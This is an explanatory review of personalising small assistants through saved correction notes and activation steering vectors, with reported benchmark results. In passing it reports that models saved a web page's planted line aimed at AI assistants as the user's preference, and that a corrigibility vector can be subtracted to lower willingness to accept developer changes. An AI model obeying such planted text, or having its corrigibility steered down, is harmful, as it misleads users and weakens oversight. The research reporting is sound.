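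More recent results suggest that models usually fail at writing instructions before they fail at following them. In the RLPE experiments, the model that followed the instructions never changed, so the whole difference between the trained and untrained Qwen came from better writing. Similarly, in the earlier tests of accumulating instructions, Llama 3.1 8B did much better with a correct list of rules than with one it had to write itself.

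Small models can write useful prompts when a program gives them the reason for each failure and tests each draft. Agrawal and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B's prompts, unchanged, to GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 9.0 points on average, compared with 12.2 from prompts it had written itself. On IFBench it gained only 2 points from Qwen3-8B's prompts and 5 from its own, so Qwen3-8B's small gain there was probably partly because it wrote weak prompts, as well as because it followed them poorly.

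The student can therefore help most by writing the note herself, or at least by checking what her assistant has saved. A larger model could also write it. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), which tested larger models, notes by the best writer led to higher accuracy for most of the models that read them. But if the larger model runs in the cloud, the student has to send it her corrections and loses some of the privacy of a local assistant.

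### When a saved rule does harm

Even an accurate note can make later answers worse. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five commercial models on 100 everyday decisions, with and without the saved line "Prefers short, simple answers". In every model, the line raised the share of answers that left out critical information. The share rose from 16 to 64 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 14 percent in Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78 and 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The student's "shorter", saved as a note, could likewise lead the model to leave out critical information when she asks about handling a chemical in the lab.

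Short answers can still be safe. When a user with an attached garage asked where to keep a generator out of the rain, Gemini's 23-word answer included a warning about distance from the house, even with the saved line in place. Cahyono also tested two remedies with a stronger version of the preference. An instruction never to omit important information mostly produced answers that acknowledged leaving something out. Having the model list the essential points before it received the user's preferences restored more of the content in four of the five models.

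Models also tend to write notes broader than what the user said. In Cahyono's tests, all five models usually recorded a passing remark about being anxious and bad with numbers as a general trait. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found the same problem with instructions meant for one situation. A judge model classified 77 to 99 percent of each model's notes about priorities as standing goals. Every model took more unsafe actions with such notes than with no memory, although the rate ranged from about 5 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 80 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since larger models make this mistake too, a small model's notes need at least as much checking.

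A note can be false from the start. Cahyono had five models summarise a web page containing one line addressed to AI assistants, and two always saved that line as the user's own preference for very short answers without warnings. A false note can also be hard to correct. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, planted a wrong step in a sum, so that 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2 came to $55 instead of $46. If the saved note kept only the total, telling the model which step was wrong didn't help, because the prices were gone. Four of eight models confidently repeated the wrong total, and the others declined to answer. An 8-billion-parameter model and a leading commercial one failed at the same point. Notes that kept the prices instead of the total let the models recalculate.

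The student can likewise save her original question and message alongside the rule. If "no tables" later spoils a timetable, she or the assistant can see that she was objecting to a table in an explanation, and narrow the rule.

The same record helps with contradictions. "Shorter" and "show the derivation" conflict as bare rules, but not if the first was a response to a conceptual question and the second to a calculation. Madaan and colleagues left incompatible entries as an open problem, particularly when several people share one memory. Tayal and colleagues add that a note can become outdated. The tests with Llama 3.1 8B showed that deleting an old rule is safer than marking it as withdrawn.

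Finally, notes take up context. Five hundred rules of 20 tokens each would add 10,000 tokens to every session, and a small model would break many of them. Retrieval and short descriptions considerably reduce the number of tokens needed. Over 200 summaries, Gao and colleagues' system used about 150,000 tokens with no memory, 300,000 with inferred preferences, and 800,000 when it inserted similar past edits in full. But short notes lose detail, and *MemoryBench* (2025) found that existing memory systems were still far from using simulated user feedback effectively or efficiently.

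## Can repeated corrections be turned into a steering vector?

Each time the physics student types "no tables" and her assistant complies, her software has two replies to the same question, one with a table and one without. The software could turn a month of these pairs into a steering vector and add it to the model's residual stream, instead of adding a written note to the context.

### Subtracting one average from another

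The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It starts with two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. The model reads every text while software records the activations at one layer. The software then averages the activations for each set and subtracts:

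*v = average of h(wanted) − average of h(unwanted)*

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two to show the arithmetic. The first is higher for prose than for tables, and the second depends mostly on the topic.

| Topic | Prose reply | Reply with a table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | (3, 5) | (1, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Spring | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |
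| Average | (3.5, 3) | (1.5, 3) | (2, 0) |

The topic cancels out of the average because both sets cover the same topics. Subtracting the spring table from the pendulum prose would give (1, 3), which mostly changes the subject from springs to pendulums. When the model answers a new question, the software adds *αv* to the activations. If *α* is 0.5, an activation of (1, 6) becomes (2, 6), which moves the reply towards prose without changing the topic. In a real model, the shift would be spread over many numbers.

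Panickssery and colleagues matched their texts even more closely. Both texts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, "A" or "B". One answer showed the behaviour and the other showed its opposite. They averaged over hundreds of pairs, which reduced the noise compared with an earlier method that used a single pair of prompts. They tried every layer and found the largest effect at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

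One of the behaviours was corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let developers change the model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. An instruction to be corrigible raised the probability to 0.79 on its own and to 0.93 when combined with the vector. Adding the sycophancy vector had much less effect, and slightly in the wrong direction, lowering the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Strong steering also made the model's writing worse, so the researchers kept the vectors' multipliers small.

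### Building the vector from corrections

Contrastive activation addition needs somebody to prepare the two sets of texts. UPSHIFT takes them from ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues treat each conversation as a session *s* and build the vector in five steps:

1. The model answers the user's question, and software averages the activations over all the tokens of this first reply. The result is *h(s,0)*.
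2. The user objects or asks for changes, and the model replies again. The software averages the activations of the later reply to get *h(s,t)*.
3. It subtracts the first average from the later one: *d(s) = h(s,t) − h(s,0)*.
4. It averages these differences over all the user's sessions to get *v*.
5. When the user asks something new, it adds *αv* to the residual stream while the model writes.

For the later reply, the researchers tried both the one after the first follow-up and the last one in the session. They also tried using only a reply's first token instead of averaging over all its tokens. The last reply, averaged over all its tokens, worked best. They picked the layer and *α* by testing on separate data. The method needs no training, and nobody has to put the preference into words.

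Averaging the differences can reduce session-specific changes while keeping the user's lasting preference. Suppose each difference is *d(s) = p + n(s)*, where *p* is that preference and *n(s)* is whatever else changed in the session, such as a move from pendulums to springs. The average over *S* sessions contains all of *p*. If the *n(s)* point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks by a factor of about √*S*, so after 60 sessions it is about 13 percent of the typical size of a single *n(s)*. Wang and colleagues' implicit-preference hypothesis is that a stable preference remains after this averaging.

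Averaging works only if most revisions follow the correction, and Qwen3-8B often failed to fix real complaints. The changes unrelated to the correction also must not share a direction. But every later reply follows a longer conversation and at least one request for changes, whoever the user is. Any shift this causes remains in the average, just as a personal preference does.

But conflicting preferences cancel along with the noise. Let the first number now stand for length and the second for tables. "Shorter" shifts the student's replies by (−3, 0), "show the derivation" by (3, 0) and "no tables" by (0, −3). If she sends each equally often, the average is (0, −1), which has no effect on length and only a third of the original effect on tables. Tripling *α* would restore the effect on tables, but no multiplier can recover her preferences about length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a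 single vector can't choose between conflicting preferences according to the task.

### Forty simulated users

To test UPSHIFT, Wang and colleagues had a language model play 40 users, each based on a public LinkedIn profile. Each simulated user held 60 four-round conversations about trending topics with Qwen3-8B, and another 60 with Qwen3-32B. Neither model had access to the profiles. The researchers then computed a vector for each user and tested it on ten new topics.

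Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the user's profile and compared pairs of replies, with no labels showing which were steered. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A lead of *D* points implies an expected win rate of *1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))*.

| Elo result | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1364.0 | 1341.9 |
| Best steering setting | 1605.2 | 1591.8 |
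| Win rate implied by the gap | 80% | 81% |
| Lead of a user's own vector over other users' vectors | 32 to 72 | 37 to 105 |
| Largest lead of a user's own vector over the same vector reversed | about 240 | about 282 |

Every steered version had a higher average rating than the unsteered model. The reversed vector did much worse than the original, so the direction of the push matters. On Qwen3-8B, the user's own vector led other users' vectors by 32 to 72 points, which implies that it would win only 55 to 60 percent of the time. If the ratings from these separate comparisons can be combined, another user's vector would give at least 169 of the 241 points that the best setting gained. That calculation is rough, partly because this control covered only five target users, but it suggests that most of the improvement was not specific to the user.

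The shared part could be the general difference between a first reply and a reply after several requests, or it could be tastes that the simulated users shared because a language model played them all. Testing a random vector would have shown whether adding any vector of that size helps. Wang and colleagues list random vectors and tests of general ability among their controls, but report results for neither. They also don't compare the vector with a written note, so we can't tell from the experiment whether UPSHIFT would work better for the student than one line of text.

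A separate test used PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user states a preference, the conversation moves to other topics, and a later question depends on the preference. At the best strength, steering raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.4 to 83.6 percent when it chose from given answers and from 68.8 to 76.4 percent when it wrote its own. Slightly stronger steering was a little less accurate. This shows that a vector can help a model act on a preference stated earlier in the conversation, which is easier than inferring one from months of complaints.

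The main weakness is that language models, rather than real people, corrected the assistant and rated the results. The LinkedIn profiles describe people's jobs and careers but not how they like their answers, so a model guessed each person's preferences, and the judging model made its own guesses from the same profile. Automatic judges can also favour the wrong reply, as the tests of uncorrected answers showed.

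The vector works only in the exact model that produced it, so the student would have to recompute it after an update, whereas a written note would carry over. The method can also strengthen preferences that are bad for the user, such as a liking for flattery or false confidence.

### A separate direction for each kind of preference

Xuan and colleagues keep five vectors per user instead of averaging everything into one. Their assistant makes suggestions without being asked, and the vectors cover when it may interrupt, which kinds of task matter most, how much it may do without permission, how it phrases things, and how it adapts to different settings. The researchers first trained an adapter for the base model, Llama 3.2 3B, on about 100,000 examples from 1,000 simulated people, so that it had reasonable defaults before a real user started using it. A compressed version ran on a smartphone.

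After each suggestion, the user can accept, reject or ignore it, rate each of the five categories from 1 to 5, and add a comment. A rejection, an ignored suggestion or a rating below 3 triggers an update. For the relevant category, the software treats the assistant's reply as the negative example and the user's comment as the positive one. It records the activation at the last token of each and updates two running averages, *μ⁺* and *μ⁻*. The direction is their difference, *v = μ⁺ − μ⁻*. The software can update a running average from its old value and a count, so the phone doesn't need to keep the conversations.

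Each category also has a strength, *α*. Complaints raise it up to a fixed limit, and it decays when no recent feedback supports it. When the assistant writes, the software adds all five directions at once:

*h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃ + α₄v₄ + α₅v₅*

Suppose each complaint adds 0.2 to the strength and each interaction without support reduces it by 10 percent. If the student complains three times that replies are too long, the strength for style reaches 0.6. After five interactions without support, it falls to about 0.35. This decay lets old preferences fade. But if only complaints count as support, a correction that works stops the complaints, so its strength falls until the long replies return.

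With the comment itself as the positive example, the model doesn't have to produce a good revision first, as it does in UPSHIFT. But the comment differs from the assistant's message in much more than the preference. It is a user's remark about that message, so some of the difference may only separate replies from complaints. Panickssery and colleagues matched their pairs to prevent this kind of confusion.

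Xuan and colleagues compared steering with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model's weights on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They used DPO as their version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4.1 simulated the users. Scores run from 0 to 1, and timing is the share of moments at which the assistant correctly chose to speak or stay silent.

| Measure | Steering | DPO |
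|---|---|---|
| Timing, familiar activities | 0.807 | 0.911 |
| Timing, new activities | 0.807 | 0.868 |
| Overall quality, familiar activities | 0.912 | 0.966 |
| Overall quality, new activities | 0.906 | 0.905 |

DPO was significantly better on activities like those in the training data, but not on new ones. The two methods are closer together in the paper's summary table than in these figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. More importantly, steering did not significantly improve the trained model on new activities. It raised timing by 0.10, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and left overall quality unchanged. Most of the improvement over the original Llama came from the shared training, which raised average timing from 0.14 to 0.82 before any personal feedback.

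Steering did have one clear advantage over adding past interactions to the prompt. When the software added the five most relevant interactions instead of steering, overall quality on familiar activities was 0.08 lower than with the trained model alone. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the extra text added noise or made the model rely too much on recent cases.

The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. The same assistant scored 0.875 for timing with GPT-4.1, 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama 3.1 70B.

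That makes the study with 34 real people especially useful, although it was small. In the first part, participants each compared ten pairs of replies to illustrated everyday situations, and they chose the personalised reply 62 percent of the time. But those replies were tailored to simulated people whom the participants knew nothing about, so the result is better evidence that the replies were sensible in general than that they suited a particular person.

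The second part tested adaptation to the participants themselves. Over ten interactions, one group's assistant never adapted, another's updated its vectors after each round, and a third's alternated between the two. The adaptive group gave the highest average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction, and the alternating group's ratings were generally in between. Some people in the alternating group could tell which replies reflected their feedback. Each group had only about 11 people, and the researchers treat the ratings as descriptive.

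Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined vectors for different writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With every method they tested, each preference had much less effect as the number of vectors grew, and stronger steering made the text less coherent. Xuan and colleagues also note that opposing directions can partly cancel. Separate vectors would let the student weaken one preference without changing the others, but they may not all work when applied together.

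### Retrieving vectors when they are relevant

The student wants short answers to conceptual questions and full derivations for calculations. A system could keep these preferences separate by storing a vector for each past interaction and looking up the relevant ones, much as the memory systems do with written corrections. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a user's past questions and responses, but not with corrections.

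To make a vector, the software runs the model twice on an old question and its recorded response, first with related material from the same user's history in the context, then with material from other people. It averages the activations over the response in each run and subtracts one average from the other. Since the question and response are identical in both runs, their content can't produce the difference, although it can in UPSHIFT. The contexts may still differ in topic or length. Du and colleagues show that the effects of such differences cancel on average only if they are balanced between the two contexts, and they don't claim that this always holds.

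FleetPilot stores two vectors per interaction, one taken just after a layer's attention step and one from the part of the layer after attention. When a new question arrives, it finds the most similar past interactions, averages their vectors at each of the two positions, and adds each average at the matching position. It also puts related history into the prompt, so the vectors supplement stored text rather than replace it.

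The table compares it with other methods that also had past examples in the prompt. For headlines and abstracts, the score measures how many words the output shares with the user's own version. For web tasks, it is the percentage of correct actions.

| Method | Headlines | Abstracts | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples only, best setting | 0.167 | 0.377 | 84.2 |
| One adapter per user | 0.178 | 0.385 | 83.9 |
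| One average vector per user | 0.169 | 0.379 | 81.4 |
| FleetPilot | 0.182 | 0.399 | 85.7 |

FleetPilot did best on all three, but by small margins, and shared words are a crude measure of personal style. Retrieval alone may not explain FleetPilot's lead over the single vector, because the two methods also build their vectors differently. FleetPilot needed little history, scoring 0.392 on abstracts with about six past interactions per user and 0.397 with about 59. The vectors took up less than 1 megabyte per user, compared with 18 megabytes for an adapter.

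For the student, retrieval could select "shorter" for a question about why the sky is blue and "show the derivation" for a question about orbital speed. Like a text search, it could also wrongly apply "no tables" to her lab timetable. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) describes GLASS, which combines one vector for a user's stable writing habits with retrieved vectors for habits that depend on the context. A similar system could apply "no tables" to every explanation and retrieve length preferences only when they fit.

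### Generating a vector from a written instruction

If the student can state the rule herself, the software may not need dozens of examples. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a setting for another network. The hypernetwork turns an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" into a steering vector.

The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model it will steer, with some later layers removed. In the best version, its inputs are the instruction and the model's activations for the current question. A final component turns the result into a vector, which the software adds at layer 20. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to bring the steered model's answers closer to example answers that follow the instruction, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 instructions, so most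 of the computation happens before the user writes anything.

They tested it on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for answering the question, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The table also includes FLAS, a later method described below.

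| Method | 2B, new instructions | 2B, trained instructions | 9B, new instructions | 9B, trained instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |
| Difference of averages | not possible | 0.178 | not possible | 0.322 |
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| HyperSteer, instruction and question | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
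| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.025 | 1.113 | 1.185 |

The full HyperSteer slightly outperformed putting the instruction in the prompt when the instruction came from its training set, but did worse on new instructions at both model sizes. The result on new instructions matters more for someone typing a new correction. Performance on them rose steadily with more training data, but each further improvement of the same size required several times as many instructions.

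The version that reads only the instruction is the closest to a stored correction, because it produces one vector for "no tables" and uses it for every question. It scored much lower than the version that makes a new vector for each question. The simple difference of averages, the kind of calculation behind UPSHIFT, did worse still. This doesn't contradict UPSHIFT's results, since the benchmark tests thousands of specific topics and formats, not a general shift in style. The benchmark also mostly rewards adding something to an answer, so it is weak evidence about a correction that asks the model to leave something out.

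A narrower experiment shows that editing descriptions of a model's activations can produce a useful fixed vector. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained one network to describe Qwen3-1.7B's activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. Vitenko took 35 points in one worked solution where the model was about to express doubt, and replaced the part of each description that predicted the next words, such as "Wait", with a prediction that the solution would continue. The vector is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals.

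Adding the fixed vector at paragraph breaks cut the model's output on school mathematics problems by 45.8 percent, while accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. On competition problems, which need longer solutions, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, and the vector didn't distinguish useful checks from pointless ones.

FLAS, from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, gives up the fixed vector. A small network reads the instruction and the current activation, moves the activation a short way, and then calculates the next move from the new position:

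*h(k+1) = h(k) + (T/N) × f(h(k), t, c)*

*c* is the instruction, *t* is the point reached along the path, *N* is the number of steps and *T* sets the overall strength. A steering vector is the special case where *f* has the same value everywhere. Jin and colleagues used three steps. With one step, the 2-billion-parameter model's score on new instructions fell from 1.015 to 0.837, so part of the advantage came from being able to change direction along the path. The method also scored 0.960 on Qwen3-4B.

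On these scores, FLAS beat a written prompt by a wide margin on the smaller Gemma and a narrow one on the larger. But *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a broader range of side effects on the same two models and found that no steering method, including HyperSteer and FLAS, had a stronger effect than a good prompt without also doing more damage.

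## How reliable is steering in small models, and what does it damage?

The physics student can already make "no tables" last by saving it in her prompt, so a steering vector is worth using only if it works better or does less harm. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test to compare prompting, fine-tuning and steering. Sun and colleagues later used the same test for HyperSteer.

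### Steering compared with a prompt

The task in AxBench is to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to everyday instructions. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary answers. Steering and fine-tuning methods learned from these examples. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to mention the concept, which went before the question.

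GPT-4o-mini then scored each new answer from 0 to 2, as in the HyperSteer tests, combining the presence of the concept, relevance to the question and fluency. Steering benefited from a search over 14 strengths for each concept. The table averages these scores over two sets of 500 concepts for each Gemma 2 model, except that full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts per set.

| Method | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
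| Instruction in the prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to the activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained single direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting scored highest and fine-tuning second (Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning), but nearly all of prompting's lead comes from the larger model. On the 2-billion-parameter model, prompting and LoReFT tied. The student's 8-billion-parameter assistant is closer in size to the larger model, on which the difference of averages, a method UPSHIFT also relies on, scored less than a quarter as much as prompting.

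The student would also have fewer examples than AxBench provides. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 24 examples per concept. On the 9-billion-parameter model, a prompt raised the overall score by 1.06, compared with 0.21 for the difference of averages and 0.09 for a LoRA adapter. On the smaller model, the prompt raised it by 0.79, the difference of averages by 0.03 and the LoRA adapter by 0.39.

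Small differences on this scale mean little. Yang and colleagues describe a check in which five people rated steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.58 with the judge's and 0.57 with each other's.

Two later papers report better results for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, re-examined sparse autoencoders, the method at the bottom of the table. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature has its own direction, so turning up a feature that corresponds to baseball can steer the model towards baseball. AxBench relied on feature labels written by a language model, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum.

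With these labels, features steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma about as well as AxBench's LoRA adapter, but less well than a prompt. The claim in the paper's subtitle that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines" overstates this result. Even the tie with LoRA is uncertain, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The new labels may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Keeping only the best-matched features also doesn't help a user whose correction matches none of them. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled" damage and recommend it more for research than for products.

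In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a steering vector's strength and direction together, which removes the need to search for a strength afterwards. They add the vector at only four tokens of the prompt, instead of at every token the model reads and writes. The best version scored higher than prompting on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma (0.803 vs. 0.698) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 vs. 1.060), but lower on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma (0.905 vs. 1.075).

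Bao and colleagues conclude that as models get larger or more capable, prompting levels off while vectors keep improving. Three models from two families are weak evidence for a trend, especially since the largest was tested on only 100 concepts. Among the small models, the vector did better than prompting at 2 billion parameters but clearly worse at 9 billion.

Vectors clearly outperformed prompts in one case, when the user's message contained requirements designed to suppress the concept. That would be useful for a safety rule but less so for a personal preference. If the student asks for a table one day, a "no tables" note will probably be easier to override than a vector.

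### Why a vector works for one request and fails for another

Average scores don't show how much steering varies. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, using 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model classified the 1.4 million answers as successfully steered, steered too little or steered too much.

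In one example, a model answers "What is machine learning?" while being steered towards emojis. With too little steering, it gives an ordinary definition. With the right amount, it adds emojis to the definition, and with too much it writes only emojis. As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked was narrow for some concepts and wide for others, and it began at different points, so no single setting suited them all.

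The next table shows the success rate, in percent, of the difference of averages. The rates appear to pool all the strengths tested, so a well-chosen strength would do better, but the columns can still be compared.

| Model | Format, such as emojis or capitals | Moves, such as asking a question | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
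| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

Formatting was the hardest thing to steer in all three models, so a correction like "no tables" is likely to be hard to enforce by steering. A written note is a more natural choice, although models also break formatting instructions fairly often.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) traces reports of this unevenness to Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that success often depended more on the dataset used to build the vector than on the model. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that vectors worked better in Llama models when the individual example pairs pointed in much the same direction as their average.

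To see why, it helps to picture the activations as two clouds of points, one for replies with tables and one for replies in prose. The steering vector runs from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. Moving along it takes almost any reply from one cloud to the other if they are far apart, but may do little if they overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the clouds overlap more, steering tends to be weaker and the vector tends to push the model the wrong way on more inputs.

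Bhattarai and Alhanai measure the separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

*S = ‖v‖² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)*

Here *v* is the steering vector, and *σ₊²* and *σ₋²* are the total variances of the wanted and unwanted activations. If the centres of the two sets of activations are 2 units apart and each set has a variance of 1, *S* is 4/2, or 2. With the same vector but a variance of 9 in each set, *S* falls to 4/18, or about 0.22. The student's replies range over pendulums, springs and orbits, which would add to the variance.

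Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the ratio on six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions. They defined steerability as how steeply the log odds of the wanted answer rise with steering strength. The correlation between the ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model and 0.76 overall, so the ratio accounts for roughly 58 percent of the variation in steerability. In artificial data where they knew the true direction of a concept, the ratio closely tracked how near the calculated vector came to that direction. Some vectors may therefore fail because noisy examples give the wrong direction. But these are correlations, and they did not test free-form replies like the student's.

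Steering can also have no effect even when a concept is present in the activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes this to the concept's direction not lining up with the model's output. Its measure of that alignment, calculated on a Gemma model, predicted which concepts would respond to steering in Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. If the model doesn't represent the concept, no steering method can work, which is one possible explanation for the failure in phi-4-mini. For sparse autoencoder features, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that how close a feature's direction is to those of other features helped predict steerability, but how often features were active together added little.

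Fan and colleagues make their prediction later, after the model has begun to answer. They generate up to six tokens with steering, run the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compare the two sets of activations. A classifier then predicts whether the full answer will have too little steering, too much or the right amount. They score the classifier with macro-F1, which gives the three outcomes equal weight and is 1 for perfect predictions. For the difference of averages, the score was about 0.8 on concepts the classifier had trained on and 0.72 on new ones.

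The classifier identified 87 to 93 percent of the cases with too much steering, but it misclassified 20 to 37 percent of the successes as too little steering. It was still accurate enough to guide a search. When Fan and colleagues used it to decide which strengths to try first, they found about 98 percent of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. This could make it practical to choose a separate strength for each question on a laptop.

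### What steering damages

A steering vector can produce the intended change and still make the model worse at other things. Yang and colleagues measured side effects in eleven areas: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Their main result was that no steering method beat a good prompt without doing more damage.

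The table shows three of their measurements on 50 concepts, each scored from 0 to 2. "Gain" is the increase in the wanted concept, and the other columns show what the model lost. A-PSR adds a trained direction at every layer and adjusts its strength at each token.

| Method | 2B gain | 2B relevance lost | 2B fluency lost | 9B gain | 9B relevance lost | 9B fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
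| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The difference of averages had the worst trade-off. On the smaller model, at the strength that gave its best overall score, it raised the score for the wanted concept by 0.31 points but lowered fluency by 0.26 and relevance by 0.27. A higher strength would not have helped. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the strength steadily lowered relevance with every steering method they tested, and at earlier layers the concept score also began to fall.

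The adapter did better, but still lost more relevance than the prompt at both sizes. A-PSR had the strongest effect. FLAS had beaten prompting in Jin and colleagues' tests, but here its overall gain was smaller than the prompt's on both models, perhaps because the concepts and prompt wording differed.

Across all eleven side effects, A-PSR did damage averaging 11 percent of each measure's range in the smaller model and 12 percent in the larger one. This average depends on how much weight each ability gets, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8 percent of them, no method had a stronger effect than the prompt while also doing less damage. This fell to about 89 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger when a few abilities got most of the weight. A user who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that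 suits them better than the prompt.

Steering also tends to do more damage when the user writes in a different language from the examples used to build the vectors. Yang and colleagues built their vectors from English examples and tested the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Of the 13 methods that had worked reasonably well, 11 reduced relevance more than they had in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. The responses usually still expressed the intended concept.

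The most worrying results for the student concern calculation. Bao and colleagues tested the two Gemma models on short versions of a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test while making them mention an unrelated concept. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 2B knowledge | 2B mathematics | 9B knowledge | 9B mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 93.0 |
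| Instruction in the prompt | 53.7 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 88.6 |
| Vector at every token | 41.5 | 10.7 | 54.2 | 8.6 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 52.9 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 68.4 |

Adding a trained vector at every token almost destroyed the models' ability to do school mathematics, although their knowledge test scores fell much less. A calculation takes many steps, and the vector can disrupt any of them. Limiting the vector to four tokens avoided most of this damage, but the models then did worse at combining the concept with a relevant, fluent answer. The smaller model's overall score for this was 0.36, compared with 0.66 with the vector at every token and 1.03 with the prompt.

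These vectors were trained to force a topic into every answer, which takes much stronger steering than a correction like "no tables" requires. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for gentler settings in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three ability tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested that fixed setting on new questions.

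The intended effects carried over well to new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the original and new questions. The models' abilities were protected less reliably. Only 37.5 percent of settings both kept their effect and stayed within the 1-point budget, compared with 72.7 percent for 3 points and 76.8 percent for 5. Part of the drop at 1 point may be statistical, because each test had at most 1,500 questions and a setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the budget.

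Some settings that passed the three tests still harmed other abilities. The student therefore couldn't rely on a general exam to check her vector and would have to test it on problems like the ones she gives her assistant.

### Adding several vectors at once

A month of corrections could produce a dozen vectors. The simplest way to apply them is to add them, which works well only if they don't interfere with each other. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between vectors for different tones. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine −0.45), while those for "casual" and "empathetic" pointed partly in the same direction (cosine 0.46).

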